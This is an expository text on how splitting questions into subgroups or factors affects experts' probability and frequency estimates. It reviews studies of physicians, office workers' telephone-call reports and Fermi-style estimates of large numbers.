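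Tversky and Koehler tested the effect of naming subgroups by asking students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the probability that a death had a natural cause at 58%. Others judged the components separately, giving 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the question removed 15 of the 34 percentage points of error.

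The same technique should make estimates for unnatural deaths less accurate. An estimate of 58% for natural causes leaves 42% for accidents, homicides and suicides, which caused about 8% of deaths. Naming those three separately should raise the 42% further.

Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of separate judgements exceeds the judgement of the whole by less when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. An interviewer may therefore do better to ask how many of 1,000 patients have a disease than how probable it is in one patient. The excess is larger when the evidence fits several possibilities at once, as when a fever gives some support to every infection on a list.

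### Physicians and unnamed possibilities

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested support theory on doctors. They gave 59 house officers at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

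| Diagnosis | Short list | Long list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

The figures for ectopic pregnancy follow from the others, since each column has to add up to 100%.

Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the long list either reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked or made those diseases more prominent. Prominence seems more likely to explain at least part of the effect, because appendicitis is the textbook cause of such pain and few doctors could have forgotten it. The patient was fictional, so there was no true answer for judging which list worked better.

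In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying after leaving hospital but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). All four were also higher than the rates in published research. Forgetting is very unlikely to explain this, because physicians know that a patient may live or die. Redelmeier and colleagues attributed the result to attention instead of memory.

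Support theory gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. If the physicians counted their belief in the outcome in the question fully, but only a fixed fraction of their belief in each of the other three, their average estimates are consistent with a fraction of about 0.4 and underlying beliefs of 6%, 13%, 33% and 48%. The discount was similar for the mechanics with incomplete fault trees, who seemed to recall unlisted causes at about a third of the rate of listed ones. Some of the mechanics' error may therefore also have come from inattention to causes they had not forgotten.

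A simpler explanation would be that people overestimate whatever probability they have to judge. To check this, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the heart attack case to 149 final-year medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the students did not overestimate both. However, *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* points out that a person who has to give a number out of 100 tends to divide the scale between the two possibilities, which draws attention to the alternative. The total of 99% may therefore depend partly on the form of the answer.

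Unpacking can change decisions too. Another 148 final-year students read about a woman with lupus, an immune disease, who had a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head. When it also named four more serious possibilities, such as bleeding around the brain, 32% did. Some students may have taken the longer list as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues answer a similar objection about the heart attack case by noting that those physicians knew colleagues were judging other outcomes, but that answer doesn't apply to the scan.

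Search planners show a similar effect. In an experiment with 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways a person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. Planners who make such a list could send rescuers to the wrong place if the person is still inside.

### When a list lowers the estimate

A more detailed description can also lower an estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) describes experiments that varied how typical the listed components were. Listing typical components had no effect, and listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from "any disease", although both descriptions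 cover the same deaths.

This contradicts the left-hand inequality in support theory. The likely reason is that people think about the listed examples instead of the ones they would have thought of themselves. The words "any disease" probably bring to mind cancer and heart disease, which provide plenty of support. After reading about cirrhosis, people may think of other unusual diseases instead. Typical examples make no difference because people would have thought of them anyway.

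The participants in these experiments gave one number for the whole description. In a subgroup question, the expert gives a number for each class, so thinking of cirrhosis can't make them overlook cancer if cancer has a separate line. But it can still affect their estimate for the last line, "any other disease", which they judge while still thinking of cirrhosis. This is another reason to give every common class its own line.

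Sloman and colleagues' result also changes how to interpret the 1994 experiment. Cancer and heart attacks are typical causes of death, so naming them probably reminded the students of little. The rise from 58% to 73% may have come mostly from adding up separate judgements. The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates showed that separate judgements can add up to too much even when nobody has forgotten anything, so a higher total does not by itself show better recall.

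### Two lists for the same patients

The number of classes on a list can also affect an estimate directly, through the pull towards equal starting shares that Fox and Clemen found even in leading decision analysts. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, they call the equal shares an ignorance prior, because they would suit someone who knew nothing about the subject. A related model, from *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treats the answer as a mixture of the person's own evidence and the equal shares. In its simplest form,

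judged probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × (classes that belong to the event ÷ all classes listed)

where *w* is the weight on equal shares, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a doctor's knowledge suggests that 2% of headache patients have a serious disease, and *w* is 0.1. A family doctor and a neurologist might each write a sensible list of subgroups, with no gaps or overlaps, for the interview.

| Question | Serious classes | All classes | Estimate of serious disease |
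| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct: serious disease or not | 1 | 2 | 6.8% |
| Family doctor's list: serious disease, migraine, tension headache, sinus infection, other harmless causes | 1 | 5 | 3.8% |
| Neurologist's list: tumour, bleeding, brain infection, other serious disease, harmless causes | 4 | 5 | 9.8% |

The doctor's estimate is more than two and a half times as high with the neurologist's list as with the family doctor's list, although the doctor has the same knowledge each time. After a test result that is five times as likely if the disease is serious, the probability becomes 35% with the neurologist's list and 16% with the family doctor's. The correct figure is 9%.

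Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. This should help them avoid neglecting unnamed diseases, but it would not remove the pull towards giving each class an equal share. If the interviewer named four serious and four harmless classes, half would be serious and the estimate would be 6.8%, the same as for the direct question. The pull would disappear only if one class in fifty were serious, and to choose that proportion the interviewer would already have to know the probability being estimated.

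Comparing answers to two different lists could help more. Switching from the family doctor's list to the neurologist's raises the proportion of serious classes by 60 percentage points and the estimate by 6 points, so *w* is 0.1. The formula then recovers the doctor's belief of 2%. The interviewer would have to give the lists to different experts, because someone who saw both might try to be consistent. The result would be reliable only if the experts had similar beliefs and gave the same weight to equal shares.

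The same calculation gives another explanation for the Stanford doctors' answers. "Everything else" was one of three classes on the short list and covered four of the six on the long list. If *w* was 0.57 and the doctors believed all along that these other diagnoses had a combined 72% chance, they would have answered 50% for the short list and 69% for the long one. On this account, the long list did not remind them of diagnoses they had overlooked.

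Equal shares don't explain the Tel Aviv answers as easily. Each physician judged whether one outcome would happen or not, so the starting share was 50%. A physician who started there and adjusted too little would end up above 50% only if they believed the outcome was more likely than not. The average estimates for living one to ten years and for living longer were both above 50%, but at most one of these outcomes can be more likely than not. Neglect of the unnamed outcomes is a better explanation, although only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so the 55% average could have been above 50% by chance.

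Even without a list, the wording of a question can suggest a number of classes. "Will Sunday be the hottest day of the week?" suggests two possibilities, so people start from a probability of one half for Sunday, whereas "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven, so they start from one seventh. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability rather than a single estimate, and their answers still depended on how the question divided the possibilities.

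### Why varied classes are hard to recall

Equal shares and inattention can both change an estimate without changing what the expert remembers. Naming subgroups could also improve recall, according to the memory model of Bordalo and colleagues. In the model, a description acts as a cue, and people are more likely to recall an experience the more it resembles the cue. Other experiences compete with it, which psychologists call interference. Someone trying to remember deaths in floods may think of an accidental drowning instead. They recognise the mistake and don't count it, but they have wasted an attempt to recall a flood death.

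If every experience in memory belongs to either A or B, the chance that an attempt to recall A succeeds is

recall of A = share of A ÷ (share of A + *c* × share of B)

where the shares are true shares, and *c* is the average similarity between members of A and members of B, divided by the average similarity among members of A. When the members of A closely resemble each other but not those of B, *c* is near 0 and almost every attempt succeeds. When A is a varied class, *c* is closer to 1 and more attempts fail. Swapping A and B gives the recall of B, and dividing the recall of A by the recall of B gives the judged odds.

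The model predicts that people overestimate a rare class when a question names it, because they try to recall the named class as often as everything else, and their attempts to recall everything else fail more often if it is varied. People give too little weight to rare members of a broad class because those members hardly resemble the typical ones.

Bordalo and colleagues use the same idea to explain a result that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People estimated that a text contained more words ending in "ing" than words with *n* as the second-to-last letter, although every word ending in "ing" has *n* in that position. Words ending in "ing" resemble each other, so they come to mind more easily than the larger, more varied group of words with *n* second to last.

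People can remember some kinds of cases better than others even when no case is especially striking. For example, a doctor may remember brain tumours better than harmless headaches partly because the tumour cases resemble each other, while harmless headaches have many different causes.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the model on students at Bocconi University in Milan. The students saw 40 words one at a time, without knowing what the questions would be. They then estimated the chance that a word drawn at random from the 40 would name an animal. Some could win a bonus for an accurate estimate.

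| Words shown | Classes in the question | Students | True share of animals | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 animals, 32 names | Animals, anything else | 244 | 20% | 22.5% |
| 16 animals, 24 names | Animals, anything else | 244 | 40% | 41% |
| 16 animals, 24 unrelated words | Animals, anything else | 241 | 40% | 52.7% |
| 16 animals, 24 names | Animals, men's names, women's names | 234 | 40% | 38.9% |

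When the other words were names and the question had two classes, the students' estimates were nearly right. Setting *c* to 0.8 for both animals and names gives 22% and 41%, which almost exactly match their average estimates.

Replacing the names with unrelated words raised the estimate for animals by almost 12 points, although the number of animals and the question stayed the same. Equal starting shares can't explain this, because both questions had two classes. Animals also made up 66% of the words students recalled, compared with 54% when the other words were names. This is good evidence that people underestimate varied classes because their members are hard to recall.

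The evidence that a subgroup question corrects the error is weaker. Splitting the names into men's and women's lowered the estimate for animals by about 2 points, as the model predicts. But the estimate went from 1 point too high to about 1 point too low, so it became no more accurate. A bias toward equal shares could also explain the drop if *w* were about 0.13, since animals were now one class of three instead of one of two. Bordalo and colleagues did not try splitting the unrelated words, where the error was large enough for a subgroup question to improve the estimate substantially.

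Under the model, splitting a class helps recall only if the members of each part resemble each other more than they resemble members of the other parts. Dividing headache patients by diagnosis should meet this condition, but dividing them by the month of their appointment probably would not. Bordalo and colleagues also suggest that the model could account for Sloman and colleagues' result, because an atypical example such as cirrhosis may direct recall towards a narrow set of diseases and interfere with memories of more common ones.

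The model leaves out exposure bias by assuming that the experiences in memory occur in their true proportions. It also assumes that people don't use statistics. Neither assumption fits a surgeon in a referral hospital who has read the published rates, so the model can explain why the surgeon's estimate might be wrong but can't predict by how much.

### When a higher total is more accurate

A subgroup total that is higher than the direct answer is closer to the truth only when the truth lies above the midpoint between them. For natural deaths, the midpoint was 65.5% and the truth was 92%, so the higher total was better. In the word experiment, splitting names into subgroups raised their estimated share from 59% to 61%, and the truth was 60%, so accuracy barely changed. The Tel Aviv physicians' estimate for living more than ten years was already too high, and splitting that outcome into shorter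 periods would probably have made the estimate worse.

An interviewer who doesn't know the true probability can often still guess whether an expert's estimate is too high or too low. Direct estimates tend to be too low for events that are common or take many forms, and too high for events that are rare, striking or all alike. The family doctor's list, which splits only the harmless causes, suits a doctor who overestimates serious disease, but it could mislead in a clinic where serious disease is common. If a doctor there believed that 40% of patients had a serious disease, the list would give 38%, which is slightly too low. Choosing a good list therefore requires some idea of the base rate, and an interviewer who is wrong about the base rate can push the expert's answer towards the same error.

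When the classes cover every possibility and the estimates total more than 100%, at least one estimate is too high, but the total doesn't show which. Scaling the answers down to 100% only partly corrects the problem. For the four heart attack outcomes, scaling gives about 9%, 16%, 34% and 42%, while the earlier calculation, which allowed for neglect of the unnamed outcomes, gave 6%, 13%, 33% and 48%. If that calculation is right, scaling leaves the estimate for the rarest outcome 50% too high. The interviewer could instead ask each physician to divide 100 similar patients among all four outcomes. This would name every alternative and use counts, but physicians would still start from an equal split of 25 patients per outcome.

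## Office workers counting their telephone calls

Most people in those experiments judged probabilities, often for hypothetical patients. Survey researchers have tested subgroup questions on how often people have done something themselves, which is easier to check. Instead of asking how often someone ate out last month, an interviewer asks separately about fast-food, Italian and Chinese restaurants, and adds up the answers. The sum is usually higher than the answer to a direct question, much as unpacking a description usually raises the probability people assign to it. Many survey researchers welcomed the higher totals because they assumed that people's main mistake was forgetting.

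But a higher total can also be an overestimate. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* found that people's counts of different kinds of personal event could add up to more than their count of all the events, even when those kinds left some events out. At least one of those counts must be wrong, but records are needed to show which.

### Reported calls and billed calls

Belli, Schwarz and colleagues (2000), in *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, had such records. In January 1996, 87 employees of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center estimated how many calls they had made from their office telephones, either in the last six months of 1995 or in the previous working week. Some gave a single total. Others answered the question in parts:

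- by month, with six answers
- by city, for long-distance calls, with twelve answers: the three cities they called most in each of three regions, and all other cities in each region
- by half-day, with ten answers for the mornings and afternoons of one week
- by hour of the day, for local calls, also with ten answers

The employees could not look anything up. The researchers then compared their answers with telephone bills, which they found for most of the employees. The table shows averages for those employees.

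| Calls and period | Question | Employees | Calls reported | Calls billed | Reported ÷ billed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-distance, six months | One total | 15 | 72.3 | 82.1 | 0.9 |
| Long-distance, six months | By month | 13 | 67.9 | 37.4 | 1.8 |
| Long-distance, six months | By city | 15 | 183.7 | 85.1 | 2.2 |
| Long-distance, one week | One total | 14 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Long-distance, one week | By half-day | 11 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
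| Local, six months | One total | 15 | 69.5 | 87.7 | 0.8 |
| Local, six months | By month | 13 | 208.9 | 72.3 | 2.9 |

The bills did not list local calls by day, so nobody could check the weekly answers about them. Those answers averaged 11.6 calls when workers were asked directly, 12.3 when they were asked by half-day and 19.3 when they were asked by hour.

In all four comparisons that the researchers could check, splitting the question increased overreporting. It also made the typical employee's answer less accurate. The average error, whether too high or too low, rose from 35 calls to 125 when employees estimated their calls city by city, and from 48 to 154 when they estimated local calls by month. For long-distance calls by month, it rose only from 35 to 41.

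The groups were small and employees varied greatly, so two of the four differences in overreporting could easily be due to chance. The evidence is strongest for local calls by month. For long-distance calls, the comparison by city is the fairest, because the two groups had made almost the same number. The employees who answered by month happened to have made fewer than half as many calls as those who gave a total, and people who have made few calls may overestimate however they are asked.

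Exposure bias can't explain these errors, since each employee had made every one of the calls. Poor cues don't fully explain them either. The city question produced a larger overestimate than the month question, although Belli and colleagues had expected cities to work better because places generally help people remember events in their lives more than dates do. One possible reason is that the city question had twelve parts instead of six. Another is that the name of a city quickly brought a few calls to mind, and people took this ease as a sign that there had been many.

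### Why the total grows with the number of classes

Belli and colleagues explain the results mainly by the category-split effect, which Fiedler and Armbruster demonstrated in 1994. After seeing a series of shapes, their participants reported more triangles in total when they counted upward-pointing and downward-pointing triangles separately. Fiedler and Armbruster attributed this to poor memory. When people remember a frequency only vaguely, their answers move towards a middle value, as in regression towards the mean. Splitting a class replaces one large number, which people tend to underestimate, with several small ones, which they tend to overestimate.

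Suppose an employee made 80 long-distance calls in six months, and that every answer this employee gives equals three quarters of the true number plus 10. Adding up the answers gives

estimated total = 0.75 × true total + 10 × number of classes

The direct question puts all the calls in one class, so the estimate is 70. Asking by month raises the estimate to 120, and asking about twelve groups of cities raises it to 180, even though the employee remembers the calls equally well each time.

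These invented figures come close to the 72 calls that employees reported for the direct question and the 184 they reported for the city question. But the formula fails for short periods. For ten half-days it would add 100 calls to a week in which the average employee made two or three, whereas employees reported about ten. People evidently know that half a day is short and lower their answers, but not by enough. The researchers could not tell whether the error grows steadily with the number of parts, because too few employees received versions with an intermediate number.

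A direct question about a short period seems to have the same problem. Employees who gave a total for one week reported 8.7 long-distance calls, which would come to 226 over six months. Those who gave a total for six months reported 72. The difference in the bills was much smaller, with 96 calls over six months at the first group's weekly rate and 82 for the second group. Some of the extra calls in the one-week reports may have been real calls that people made in an earlier week.

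The category-split effect can also change which of two groups seems larger. Hofmann and Windschitl (2008), in *Judging a Group by Sampling Members*, had 67 students at the University of Iowa read, one at a time, statements by 27 members of an imaginary committee. Fifteen members supported raising the fees that church groups paid to use a park, and 12 opposed it. The opponents all belonged to one church in the version some students read, and were split 5, 4 and 3 among three churches in the version the others read.

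| | True number | Opponents from one church | Opponents from three churches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents, average estimate | 12 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| Supporters, average estimate | 15 | 14.5 | 12.1 |

Students who read about the divided minority therefore thought it outnumbered the majority. A second experiment with 78 students gave almost the same result. Unlike in the triangle experiment, the students saw different groups as well as answering different questions, so part of the effect may have arisen while they were reading.

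Hofmann and Windschitl assume that answers move towards the average size of the groups, which was 6.75 when there were four groups. The figures fit this fairly well. Students put the three small groups at 5.9, 5.4 and 4.7, about halfway between the true numbers and 6.75. Their estimate for the large group moved about a third of the way towards 6.75.

In this version of the account, overestimates for the small groups exactly cancel underestimates for the large ones, so the total shouldn't change. The students' answers added up to 26 and 28 members, close to the correct 27. This kind of drift cannot explain why office workers reported too many calls in total, because answers for six months that only moved towards their own average would still have added up to the right number. The workers' answers must also have been pulled towards some figure other than that average, perhaps the number of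 calls that sounded normal for a month.

An expert can make either error. If the interviewer fixes the total, for example by asking the expert to divide 1,000 patients among several diseases, splitting a category into subgroups can change only the proportions. Without a fixed total, splitting can also inflate the expert's estimate of the number of patients.

### Counting occasions and applying a rate

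Menon (1997) found that splitting a question can help. In the experiment, which Belli and colleagues describe, participants spent a week keeping diaries of three things they did regularly, such as washing their hair, and three they did irregularly, such as drinking from a water fountain. They then answered either direct or subgroup questions about how often they had done each. Subgroup questions made the reports more accurate for irregular behaviour but not regular behaviour. People who answered direct questions had overreported the irregular behaviour, and splitting reduced this error, although the category-split effect should have made it worse.

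The cues do not always help. In Menon's earlier dissertation, *Judgments of behavioral frequencies*, they did not bring reports closer to the diaries and seemed to interfere with how people naturally judge frequency.

People use several methods to judge how often they do something. Conrad, Brown and Cashman (1998), in *Strategies for Estimating Behavioural Frequency in Survey Interviews*, telephoned 106 Americans and asked how often in the past month they had done things such as shopping for groceries or having their car repaired. After each answer, people explained how they had reached it. The table covers answers above zero. Conrad and colleagues could not classify most of the remaining answers.

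| How people reached the answer | Share of answers | Average answer | Extra seconds for each event reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted the occasions they remembered | 27% | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| Recalled a rate, such as "every Friday" | 15% | 7.8 | no clear increase |
| Worked out a rate, for instance from last week | 12% | 11.1 | 0.15 |
| Took a rate and adjusted it for exceptions | 9% | 11.9 | no clear increase |
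| Turned a general impression into a number | 18% | 12.3 | no clear increase |

The response times support people's own explanations. Someone who recalls occasions one by one should take longer to reach a larger number, while recalling a rate takes the same time whether it is high or low. People mostly counted occasions when they were few, irregular and unlike each other, and used rates when they were regular. Those who had only an impression, such as "a lot", often gave a multiple of five.

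This helps to explain why Menon and Belli got different results. Menon found that splitting the question led more people to count. Counting works for irregular behaviour because people can tell the occasions apart and have no reliable rate to use instead. Someone who washes their hair every morning already has an accurate rate, and would probably do worse trying to remember seven nearly identical mornings. The office workers had made about 80 long-distance calls in six months, which is too many to count, and few can have been memorable. They probably had no fixed rate either, so asking them about each month would just produce six vague impressions instead of one.

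If a question leads people to count more occasions, it has probably improved their answer, because people who count are more likely to leave occasions out than to invent them. Conrad and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when people aren't counting. They did not check whether their own respondents' answers were accurate.

Means and Loftus (1991), in *When personal history repeats itself*, found a similar contrast in how people remember a year of visits to the doctor. They checked some of the reports against medical records. People relied on memories of individual visits more for irregular events, such as injuries, than for regular appointments, and they recalled serious conditions better than minor ones. Belli and colleagues conclude that splitting may work even over a long period if the events are few and distinctive and the cues are good.

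The regularity of events also matters when people report amounts of money. *Using Decomposition as a Questioning Strategy to Improve the Accuracy of Reporting* (Dykema and Schaeffer, 2006) compared parents' reports of child support payments with court records in three surveys. The earliest survey asked how many payments the parent had missed and what the year's total was. If the parent had missed none, the researchers entered the amount owed. The second survey went through the year month by month. The third asked whether there had been "even one" payment, then went through the payments according to the schedule the family was supposed to follow.

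Dykema and Schaeffer conclude that questions work better when their parts match the way the events occur. Their results only partly support this. The last survey was the most accurate overall, but its lead came from families with no payments, and the "even one" question may explain most of that lead. Among families with payments, the month-by-month survey had the smallest average errors, but the earliest survey had the most answers that were exactly right. The earliest survey also did best on most measures for families with ten to twelve payments a year. Entering the amount owed is in effect applying a rate, which Menon's results suggest should work well for regular events. However, none of these differences was statistically significant, and the surveys were years apart.

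### Specialists estimating their own work

Nobody in these studies estimated professional cases. Some researchers have checked specialists' estimates of their own work against records, but they did not compare direct questions with subgroup questions about the same quantity.

The closest parallel is a study at a German university hospital, *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative* (Becker, Kempf and colleagues, 2010). A medical student followed ward doctors for a full working day and timed what they did. Afterwards, 31 of the doctors estimated how long they spent on their work each day.

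| | Measured minutes | Estimated minutes | Estimated ÷ measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole working day | 659 | 644 | 1.0 |
| Documentation | 148 | 226 | 1.5 |
| Talking with patients | 79 | 133 | 1.7 |
| Talking with relatives | 6 | 43 | 7 |

The doctors were almost exactly right about the whole day but overestimated every part, especially the smallest. Their three estimates leave 242 minutes for all other work, which took 426. An interviewer who added up such estimates would probably have got a worse total for the working day than one who asked for it directly. The doctors presumably knew when their shifts usually began and ended, whereas conversations with relatives were short and irregular. Becker and colleagues suggest that the doctors also overestimated because conversations under time pressure feel longer than they are. The doctors were also describing a usual day, while the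 student had timed a particular one.

Radiologists' errors followed a similar pattern. *Reality check* (2006) compared 105 American radiologists' estimates with the results of 336,128 screening mammograms they had read.

| Recommendation after a mammogram | True rate | Estimated rate | Estimated ÷ true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More imaging at once | 9.1% | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| Follow-up after a short interval | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 |
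| Biopsy or a surgical opinion at once | 0.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

The error ratio was larger for rarer recommendations. The category-split effect would produce this pattern, but so would availability bias if radiologists remember the women they sent for a biopsy better than they remember the other women. Estimates also cannot fall far below a rate of 0.6%. These radiologists regularly received feedback on their performance, but it did not prevent the errors.

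Surgeons' estimates of their own operations are harder to fit to one explanation. Milman, Murji and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Surgeon Self-Reflection on Hysterectomy Quality Metrics*, asked 84 gynaecological surgeons in Canada how many hysterectomies they had performed in six months. As a group they were nearly right, with a median difference of one operation from the records. But they underestimated the share of operations with complications by a median of 7 percentage points. The category-split effect should produce an overestimate, because complications are the smaller class, and so should availability bias, because complications are presumably more memorable. The surgeons may not have heard about every complication, which would be exposure bias, or they may have preferred a flattering answer.

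Six surgeons at a British hospital did much worse at estimating how often they performed a less common operation. In Ashmore, Hunter and Boddy (2021), *Variation Between Observed and Perceived Volume of Antireflux Operations*, they estimated that they each performed about 22 operations for acid reflux a year, but the records showed about 7. All six overestimated, although an operation is far more distinctive than a telephone call. They may have been applying a rate from busier years instead of counting, and the records included 2020, when the pandemic disrupted planned surgery in many hospitals.

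The results with telephone calls should apply best to cases that are frequent and alike, such as a doctor's ordinary headache patients. Asking about these patients month by month would probably produce a larger estimate without helping the doctor remember more of them. Brain tumours are rare and distinctive enough for the doctor to count, so the same interview could combine a count of the serious cases with an impression of the harmless ones. If asking by month inflated the estimate of harmless cases, the estimated share of tumours would fall, but there would be no reason to expect it to fall by the right amount.

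Belli and colleagues did not test availability bias itself, because they had no striking class of calls to compare with an ordinary one. Naming subgroups could therefore still help experts remember ordinary cases better relative to striking ones. Inflated counts matter less when the interviewer wants a share instead of a number, but counts of small classes tend to be inflated by a larger factor than counts of big ones, so the estimated shares of rare diseases would still be too high.

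An interviewer can ask how the expert reached an answer, as Conrad and colleagues did, to find out which kind of answer it is. A count of a few distinct cases deserves more trust than a round number based on an impression. A rate deserves trust if it comes from a timetable or schedule, but less if the expert worked it out from last week, because people seem to overestimate counts for short periods.

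## Estimating large unknown numbers from their factors

The office workers who counted their telephone calls month by month reported too many, partly because each extra category added its own overestimate. Factor questions carry a different risk, because the interviewer multiplies the answers and therefore any errors in them. These answers are quantities of different kinds, such as a population, a percentage and a yearly rate. Researchers have mostly tested factor questions on large numbers that hardly anyone remembers but that researchers can look up in almanacs.

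### Polaroid film and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave such problems to 151 students at the Wharton School. About half estimated each answer directly, and the rest answered questions about its factors. One problem was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The table shows the six factor questions for this problem, with invented answers.

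| Question | Invented answer | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people lived in the United States? | 200 million | 200 million people |
| How many people were in the average family? | 4 | 50 million families |
| What percentage of families owned a camera? | 80% | 40 million families |
| What percentage of those owned a Polaroid camera? | 25% | 10 million owners |
| How many packs of film did each owner use that year? | 6 | 60 million packs |
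| What percentage of the film was colour? | 75% | 45 million packs |

The true number was 51 million, so this imaginary student's error ratio would be 1.1. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the questions without knowing the true answers. They chose parts that people generally know something about and relied heavily on percentages, which can't exceed 100 and so rule out absurdly high answers.

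The students answered in three groups, one of which received only three of the five problems. The table gives the range of the groups' median error ratios.

| Problem | True number | Direct question | Factor questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3 to 5.9 | 2.2 to 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 5.1 to 21 | 2.1 to 7.0 |
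| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 9.0 to 103 | 2.1 to 7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a contest | 66.5 million | 351 to 831 | 148 to 185 |

Asking about factors reduced the median error in 11 of the 13 comparisons, left it unchanged in one, and raised it only from 5.9 to 6.0 in the other. It also prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco problem, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of answers built from factors.

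A radio station had promised a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most handwritten cards naming a brand of chewing gum. The postcard problem was to estimate how many cards were sent in altogether. People were asked about four factors: the population of the Philadelphia area, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those students who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. Even with these questions, the typical answer was wrong by a factor of more than 100. If about 5 million people lived in the area and 7% were in high school, there were 350,000 students, who would have had to write 190 cards each even if all of them took part. Guessing that half took part and sent ten cards each gives 1.75 million, which is 38 times too low. Nearly all of the difficulty remained in estimating the number of cards per student.

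### Ten problems, from a coin to the world's wheat

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that factor questions help only with large numbers that people are very unsure about. They first reanalysed a 1988 study with similar problems. Factor questions had cut the median error ratio from 99 to 3 for six large numbers on which people disagreed widely, but had raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller numbers on which people agreed more closely, such as the number of physicians. Because MacGregor and Armstrong had drawn the line between large and small after seeing the data, they ran a new experiment. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The table shows the geometric means of the error ratios.

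| Problem | True number | Direct question | Factor questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
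| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Factor questions reduced the error for five of the six large numbers and increased it for three of the four small ones, but five of the ten differences could easily be due to chance. Factor questions clearly helped with the coin, the area, the car accidents and the wheat. They clearly hurt only with the immigrants, so the evidence that they harm estimates of small numbers comes mainly from that one problem.

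MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Their published figures for car accidents are also inconsistent. They report that a quarter of the estimates built from factors were at most about 1.2 million and another quarter were at least 63 million, so the average error ratio must have been at least 2.7, not the published 1.9. That would still be an enormous improvement on 93.

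Asking people to estimate factors mostly prevented huge errors and did not produce more answers that were nearly right. Across all ten problems, 9.0% of the estimates built from factors were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct estimates. People were overconfident with both methods, expecting 32.6% and 38.9% of their answers, respectively, to be that close. An expert who can already estimate a quantity to within 10% therefore has little reason to split it into factors.

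### How errors in factors combine

In a product, the relative errors multiply:

estimate ÷ true value = (first factor's estimate ÷ its true value) × (second factor's estimate ÷ its true value) × …

If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors nearly cancel, and the product is 4% too low.

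With more factors, the result depends on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose there are *k* factors, people typically get each one wrong by an error ratio of *r*, and their answers are as often too high as too low. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two factors, measured on a logarithmic scale, then

typical error ratio of the total = *r* to the power √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ)

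The table applies this to four factors with a typical error ratio of 2 each.

| Relation between the errors | Correlation | Typical error ratio of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tend to offset each other | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| Independent | 0 | 4 |
| Tend to go the same way | 0.5 | 9 |
| Always go the same way | 1 | 16 |

Independent errors partly cancel, but the total is still less accurate than any single factor. If estimates of four factors are each off by a ratio of *r*, and the errors are independent, the total is typically off by *r* squared. Splitting the question therefore helps only if *r* squared is smaller than the direct answer's error ratio, which would explain why factor questions work best when people know almost nothing about the total. For car accidents, people could have been off nearly tenfold on each of the four factors and still matched the direct answer's accuracy. For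 the number of presidents, an average error of more than about 11% per factor would have made the estimate worse than the direct answer.

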